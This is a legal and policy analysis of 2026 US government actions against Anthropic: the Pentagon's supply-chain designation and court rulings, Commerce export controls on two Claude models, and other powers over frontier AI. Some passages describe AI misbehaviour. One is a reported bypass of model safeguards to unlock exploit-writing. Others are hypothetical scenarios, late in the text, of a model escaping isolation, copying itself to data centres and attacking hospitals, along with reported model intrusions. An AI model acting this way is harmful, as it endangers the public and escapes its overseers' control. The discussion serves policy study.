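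She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, since a short explanation of how the models work would have corrected Michael's mistake. She cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it or Hegseth's ban on contractors.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation stayed in force throughout. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The three judges, who later decided the case, weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States was then in conflict with Iran.

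On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. He read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude in a way that denies users a function, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

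The absence of a remote switch did not change Katsas's view, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one in training. He also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had drawn a different conclusion from one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to remove the problem.

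| Question | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person, whatever the motive |
| What control does Anthropic have? | None over an installed model | It shapes every new version |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
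| Was notice afterwards enough? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, because speed was necessary |
| Were milder measures considered? | The record mentions none | A clean break avoided a slow study of every use |

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson added that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

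### How far the two courts disagree

The courts can both be right about the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts were considering decisions that Hegseth made on March 3 and that rested mainly on the same memorandum. They differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained most of the insults and the widest bans. Katsas had only the Pentagon's exclusion before him, and could more easily treat it as the result of a failed negotiation.

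The government's strongest argument is that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and a commander cannot easily replace one during an operation. Cancelling the Pentagon's own contract would also have left Claude inside products that other contractors supplied.

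The argument is hard to apply to the two limits that started the dispute, because Lin found that they existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic could complain or sue if it believed a customer had broken the contract, but neither would stop the software from running. Claude's training could stop it from doing a task, and that is the better ground for the majority's decision. But any AI company's model may refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than similar AI models.

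Henderson has the better reading of the statute. If "deny" means only declining to allow something, very many ordinary software licences would qualify, and Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to narrower threats. In favour of Katsas's reading, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010, and presumably meant something by the change. But it could have meant to cover domestic saboteurs, and not suppliers who state their limits openly.

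On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 Act, though not under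 section 3252.

### Export licences by private letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. A company usually learns from the published rules whether it needs a licence, but the bureau can also send it a private "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs one for a particular export, even if the published rules did not require it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and has often followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

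Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an engineer from India, it may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to India. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons under the rule.

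### The letter of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use. In April it had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

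Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards. Doing so would have given users the models' unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them.

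Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. It also said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. If competitors' models did have the same weaknesses, restricting one company would have protected the public very little. The government's concern was still reasonable, because a bypass matters more in a model that is better at attacking computers, and officials had to decide quickly whether to believe the company that had built it.

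On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the public model. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models and Anthropic restored access. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts complained that the process behind the reversal was opaque. It also notes that the shutdown reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology.

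The order was a sharp change for an administration that had boasted of leaving AI companies alone. In May 2025, Commerce had announced it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exports of AI technology, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Ten days before the letter, Executive Order 14409 had called for a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

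A user of a hosted model sends a question over the internet to a computer that Anthropic controls or rents and gets back an answer, but the model stays on that computer. To require a licence, Commerce had to show that it could control the model under its rules and that the user receives the model.

The rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, plausibly qualify because anyone who copies them can run the model. The 2025 rule that the administration had abandoned covered weights for this reason. Lutnick's letter instead named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that they were needed to develop, produce or use.

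The bigger obstacle is that users do not receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also treated remote use of software as not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Software companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

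Commerce could answer that an AI model reveals more than ordinary software does. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that answers reveal nothing. But the regulations already treat a similar case differently. Programmers can, with effort, work out much of a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. If the possibility of such copying does not make sharing that version a release, it is difficult to see why distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

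Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a more promising theory, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An answer certainly reaches the user. The theory would also fit the reported danger better, since officials feared what Claude might produce for a foreign attacker. But it would not easily support Lutnick's order, which covered every question from every foreigner, including harmless ones such as requests for recipes.

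The letter's stated grounds were also narrower than its effect. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but the regulation can hardly justify requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer or a Japanese student. Anthropic also had a possible defence in an exception for software already widely available, which would fit Fable 5 much better than the closely held Mythos 5.

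Commerce would therefore probably have lost a case about ordinary users. Its case would have been stronger for any foreign Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. Yet Lutnick's second letter exempted the company's foreign staff for Mythos 5 and left public access to Fable 5 restricted.

The bureau's history would have further weakened its position, because under the reasoning in the *Bunte* candy case a court could have counted the bureau's three opinions as evidence that it had no such power. Members of Congress have also introduced a Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill is difficult to explain if Commerce already had the power, though officials could say it would only make an existing power clearer.

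### A lawsuit without Anthropic

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to challenge the letter. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models' answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic controls. A week later Commerce withdrew the restrictions, ending most of what the company wanted a judge to stop.

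Anthropic was well placed to judge whether the letter was lawful, but it also had strong reasons to bargain. It needed Commerce's permission to restore two models, and even a quick lawsuit could have taken longer than the 18 days the restrictions lasted. Investors were also watching, since the company had filed for a share offering on June 1. Merrill Lynch had faced similar pressure to settle before any court had weighed the evidence against it.

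Congress can ask what Commerce demanded in return. In October the Congressional Research Service suggested that legislators consider how restricting particular models affects AI companies' revenue, and whether government action against one company's safety measures discourages others from investing in safety.

### A contract dispute and a reported bypass

The evidence about Claude had barely changed when the Pentagon acted in March. According to its own record, the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2. Policy had changed, beginning with Hegseth's January order on lawful use, and so had the military's dependence on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that until shortly before the designation, Claude was the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That dependence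 explains why officials objected so strongly to Anthropic's conditions. It also weakens their claim that Anthropic was dangerous, since they planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

Commerce, by contrast, had new evidence. Three days after the two models were released, somebody reported a way past their safeguards. Commerce's action looks more like the revivals that followed the discovery of Merrill's emails, except that Spitzer published his evidence and Commerce did not. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The bypass report is enough to explain the timing, but only evidence of how officials treated similar reports involving other companies could show whether they would have acted as harshly against a company they liked.

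Officials in both cases also chose a drastic measure where a milder one might have been enough. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude and required its contractors to stop using it in military systems. Commerce had no obvious power to order Anthropic to repair a safeguard, so it used its export powers, which in practice worked as a recall. As Ayres and Braithwaite describe, a regulator with only one harsh sanction must choose between doing nothing and doing too much.

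### How speed and secrecy limited review

Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, even on an accelerated schedule. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before that ruling. A victory for Anthropic would have cancelled the exclusion, but the company would still have had to win back work that the military had already moved elsewhere. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed on terms for classified use with xAI, Google and six other technology companies.

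Hegseth used the law's exception for urgent cases to skip the normal notice, and Anthropic received the supporting documents only on March 19, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). It then asked him to reconsider, and he refused on June 3. The D.C. Circuit held that any error in skipping the earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to him and failed. But Hegseth had already announced on February 27 that his decision was final. A chance to respond before the decision would have been more useful, especially since Michael had misunderstood how much control the company had over an installed model.

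In the export case, secrecy mattered more than delay. Commerce did not publish its letter, which became public only after Bloomberg obtained it on June 16. For four days, customers who had lost access could not tell which law the government was using or what Anthropic had to do to comply. Secrecy can be justified when a public explanation would tell attackers how to get past a safeguard, but Commerce could have published its legal grounds without revealing the method.

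## Other federal and state powers over frontier AI

Supply-chain exclusion and export controls are only two of the powers that officials might apply to an AI company. In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, tried to predict which ones they would use. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined whether the federal government could, without a new law, track and license AI chips and the training and release of advanced models. LawAI concluded that the government could not build a complete system this way, but assessed eleven groups of existing powers that might support part of one. The table gives the paper's main entries in order of expected usefulness.

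| Power | LawAI's forecast in 2024 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reasonably likely to see further use | Trump ended a reporting duty in 2025; the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in 2026 |
| Export controls | New uses likely in the near future | Commerce restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days |
| IEEPA, the emergency powers law | Already in use on cloud computing | Little further use on AI |
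| Section 606(c) of the Communications Act | Unlikely | Not used |
| Conditions on federal contracts and grants | Reasonably likely | The Pentagon demanded terms that removed a company's limits |
| FTC Act | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking | The FTC demanded information about chatbots |
| Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely | Not used |

The ranking held up fairly well, although the top two powers were easier to predict because they were already in use on AI in 2024. LawAI predicted what officials would want less well. It imagined contract clauses requiring safety reviews before a model's release, but Defense Secretary Hegseth used contract terms to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The list also left out supply-chain exclusion and, because it covered only federal powers, the charity and consumer laws the states relied on.

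### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government make private companies produce what the country needed for defence. Three of its seven titles remain in force.

- Title I lets the president require companies to put certain contracts ahead of others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III lets the president pay for new industrial capacity with subsidies, loans and purchase commitments.
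- Title VII contains a mixture of other powers. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and section 708 lets competitors cooperate under an approved agreement with a defence against antitrust suits.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal agencies used Title I to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. But no president has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War. Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense". In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the Act as a general tool of economic intervention. The last long renewal expired in September 2025, but the Act was in use again by June 2026, when Trump invoked it over munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited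 capacity, supply chains*.

President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training or planning to train very large models. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than developers had used for any model then public. Companies had to describe their training and security measures, say who held the models' weights, and hand over the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The scheme started in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

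President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears to have relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Commerce had mostly used for one-off surveys of industries that mattered to defence. Commerce had last surveyed AI in 1994. The order's continuous reporting duty was new. The use of section 705 in peacetime had also long made some officials uneasy. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that surveying companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in them.

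Critics of the 2023 order said that the Defense Production Act was meant to support production, not to restrict it. LawAI found this argument legally dubious, and it does seem weak against a reporting requirement, which restricts very little. No court had ruled on the question when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Compelled testing and compelled service

An order to submit a model for government testing would go further than an order to report a company's own test results. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the Defense Production Act. They read Title VII as provisions for administering the Act, which let officials look for weak points in supply chains. Even on a broader reading, a power to obtain information would not let the government stop a release.

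LawAI described how Title I could substitute for licensing. Commerce could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work over training dangerous models. LawAI called this use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and thought it unlikely. It would also face the objection that defeated the 2026 tariffs, since no president had found such a licensing power in the Act in more than 70 years.

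In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Title I of the Act fits this demand better than it fits licensing, because the military was already a customer and wanted more of a product it considered essential. Ordering Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers would have been a fairly ordinary use of the law.

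Hegseth already had Claude but objected to the contract's terms. A court would have had to decide whether the power to set the order in which a company fills contracts also covers what those contracts permit. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been even harder to justify, since it amounts to ordering a different product. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no judge considered either question.

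Section 708 may prove the most useful part of the Act for AI because it depends on consent. Rival developers risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to slow down or exchange commercially sensitive information. With the president's approval, they could share warnings about dangerous capabilities or agree to pause training when one of them finds such a capability. The Pentagon has shown interest in using this section for other industries. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, said he wanted companies to be able to "work together, essentially collude" on supply problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

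### Executive Order 14409

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. Some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI". Trump postponed an early version of Executive Order 14409 and signed the final version on June 2. By then the administration had cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

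The order created a voluntary process that works in four steps.

1. National security agencies write a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that meets the classified threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
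4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with operators of critical infrastructure in mind.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

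Both a May draft and the final order disclaim any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The disclaimer mattered politically but changed little in law, because a president cannot create a licensing system by order alone and this order cited no statute that would support one. Just Security expected courts to stop any attempt to impose compulsory permits on that basis.

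### From voluntary review to requests

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two newest models. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

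Commentators on the left and the right concluded that the government was now licensing models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning critic of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

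OpenAI acted at the government's request. The evidence that it did so out of fear is circumstantial and rests mainly on timing, since the request came two weeks after the Anthropic letter. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model. But a developer that had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline would have been reckless to assume it could refuse without consequences. Because OpenAI agreed, it had no order to challenge, and no court could decide whether the government had the power to insist.

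The administration finished the framework for the voluntary reviews in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had shown it to large companies but had mostly left out developers of open models. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than classifying a benchmark, because the government could tell companies their obligations without revealing how the NSA tests for cyberattacks.

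On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported the vice president's statement that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments as a path to self-regulation but thought they left other questions open.

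The FTC could give such promises some legal force. A company that publicly promises independent audits and then does not carry them out may have deceived its customers, even though the promise was voluntary.

### Six powers in reserve

| Power | Holder | Evidence it could obtain | Remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | Demands in an investigation; industry studies without suspicion | Orders, audits, deletion of a model | Usually no penalty for a first violation |
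| IEEPA | President | Records of dealings with foreigners | Bans on transactions, frozen assets | Requires a foreign link and an emergency |
| Section 606(c) | President | Little before a seizure | Closure or control of equipment | Old wording about radio navigation |
| Atomic Energy Act | Energy Department and US attorney general | Answers from the model itself | Injunction, permits | Free speech and proof of knowledge |
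| Securities laws | SEC | Subpoenas; review of share offerings | Stop order, penalties, return of profits | Needs a misleading statement to investors |
| Charter revocation | State attorney general, through a court | Subpoenas, company records | Dissolution | Too drastic for most offences |

The FTC's legal authority is the broadest fit for frontier AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. That would cover false claims about safety, which the states are already suing OpenAI over. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could argue on this basis that releasing a dangerous model without proper testing is unlawful.

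The FTC has also sued companies for failing to take reasonable care of customers' information, and most agreed to better practices and outside audits. Several settlements required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. LawAI thought the FTC could use such cases to build a partial substitute for licensing, though commentators have called the agency's unfairness power an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.

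The FTC's early AI cases concerned smaller companies that used AI to deceive people. In August 2023, for example, it sued Automators, which had exaggerated what its AI tools could do for customers. In September 2025 it used section 6(b), its power to study an industry, to demand information about companion chatbots from OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent and four other companies. The FTC can use section 6(b) without suspecting wrongdoing, so it could order every frontier developer to report on its safety tests, but it could not use such a study to stop a release.

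IEEPA covers transactions that involve a foreign country or national. In January 2024 Commerce proposed using it to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any that might be training models for cyberattacks. LawAI suggested that a president could also make safety evaluations a condition of selling AI subscriptions abroad.

That would not affect American customers, and IEEPA exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's weights or answers. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject it as a basis for general model reviews. The 2026 tariff ruling strengthens their case.

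The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosing data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons if there is reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States or help a foreign country. A capable model might work out such data from public information, even if its developer never gave it any secrets. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design the weapons, so its experts could recognise a dangerous answer. If a model is on public sale, they could start by asking it questions, without a subpoena.

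The department could then ask the attorney general to seek an injunction, or write rules that treat models without certain safeguards as likely to produce secret data. The developer would reply that a ban on publishing is a prior restraint, the restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. The government won such an injunction in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, but abandoned the case after others published similar information. In a case against an AI developer, the government would also have to show that the developer had reason to expect harm from a general-purpose product. A warning from the department's own experts might provide that evidence.

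Charter revocation is the oldest of these powers. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. The state could gather evidence with the subpoenas it already uses. A court would probably prefer a milder order, as an Ohio court did with Standard Oil in 1892, because dissolution would punish employees, customers and investors for the managers' decisions.

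Dissolution might not make anyone safer either. A court would normally have to arrange the sale of the company's assets, including its models, and the buyer could be less careful than the original owner. Delaware also earns much of its public revenue from incorporating companies, which gives its officials a reason to avoid alarming them. The threat of dissolution could still have some effect in Delaware, where the attorney general can begin with milder remedies under charity and consumer law.

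### A misleading prospectus

New evidence could lead the SEC to use its old power over share offerings against an AI company. Suppose a company sells shares to the public in 2027 and tells investors in its prospectus that it tests experimental models in isolation from the internet. Six months later, one of its models breaks into a hospital's network. Internal messages show that engineers had reported escapes to their managers before the sale.

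This would be close to a conventional securities case. The SEC brought a similar one in 2019 against Facebook, which had warned investors that other companies might misuse its users' data when it already knew that one had. Facebook paid $100 million. The SEC would have to show only that the company had misled investors on a material point, not that the tests were dangerous. Some provisions on selling securities also cover careless misstatements, so the SEC might not need to prove intent to deceive.

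The ban on securities fraud applies to private sales of securities as well as public ones, although the SEC does not review the documents for private sales in advance. Basu describes a *New York Times* report, published on September 29, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other organisations' systems. That day, OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

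A company can reduce its exposure to SEC enforcement by disclosing incidents fully. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would make it hard for investors to claim that they had not been told of the danger. But a general warning would not excuse a false statement about a particular safeguard.

Sam Altman has said OpenAI will delay its public offering until it can "make confident safety decisions", which postpones the SEC's first chance to question the company through a formal review. The commission's leaders might also prefer to leave the matter to private lawsuits, especially while the White House favours self-regulation. New York's attorney general could then use the Martin Act, as Spitzer did against Merrill Lynch.

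The most likely trigger is therefore a public incident followed by the discovery of messages that contradict the company's prospectus. An incident alone would show that the company's controls had failed, but not that the company had lied about them.

### An emergency shutdown

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act depends much more on a crisis. After declaring a war or national emergency, the president can close or take control of certain equipment if national security or defence requires it. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers in several American data centres and uses them to attack hospitals and power companies. The developer cannot stop it, and some data centre owners refuse to shut down because other customers depend on them.

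The president could act within hours, without the notice and comment that a new rule requires. The Federal Reserve was able to revive its emergency lending power over a weekend in 2008 for similar reasons. A president responding to an attack on hospitals would also face pressure to use any power that seemed remotely suitable.

The wording of section 606(c) would be a serious problem for using it on frontier AI. It covers devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and that are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress seems to have had in mind radio beacons that could guide enemy aircraft. A government lawyer could argue that the section covers data centres, because computers emit radiation in that range and a networked data centre can help somebody navigate. But that reading would cover almost any networked computer, and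 courts have been most suspicious of relying on old statutes when the claimed power is that large. According to LawAI, no president has ever used section 606(c).

Pending legislation could also count against the president. Members of Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Center for American Progress, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing models to a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Subramanyam's proposal. If Congress rejected a shutdown power, a court could treat the rejection as a sign that section 606(c) did not already grant it, as the Supreme Court did with the FTC's failed request in the *Bunte* candy case. If Congress passed a shutdown power, the president would not need to rely on section 606(c)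 for it.

The president would also have easier options, since most data-centre owners would probably disconnect computers that were attacking hospitals, particularly if the FBI showed them the evidence. The emergency power would matter only if a company refused or officials could not find the owner in time, and it would not cover copies of the AI running abroad. A court might later rule the order unlawful, but probably only after the computers had been off for days.
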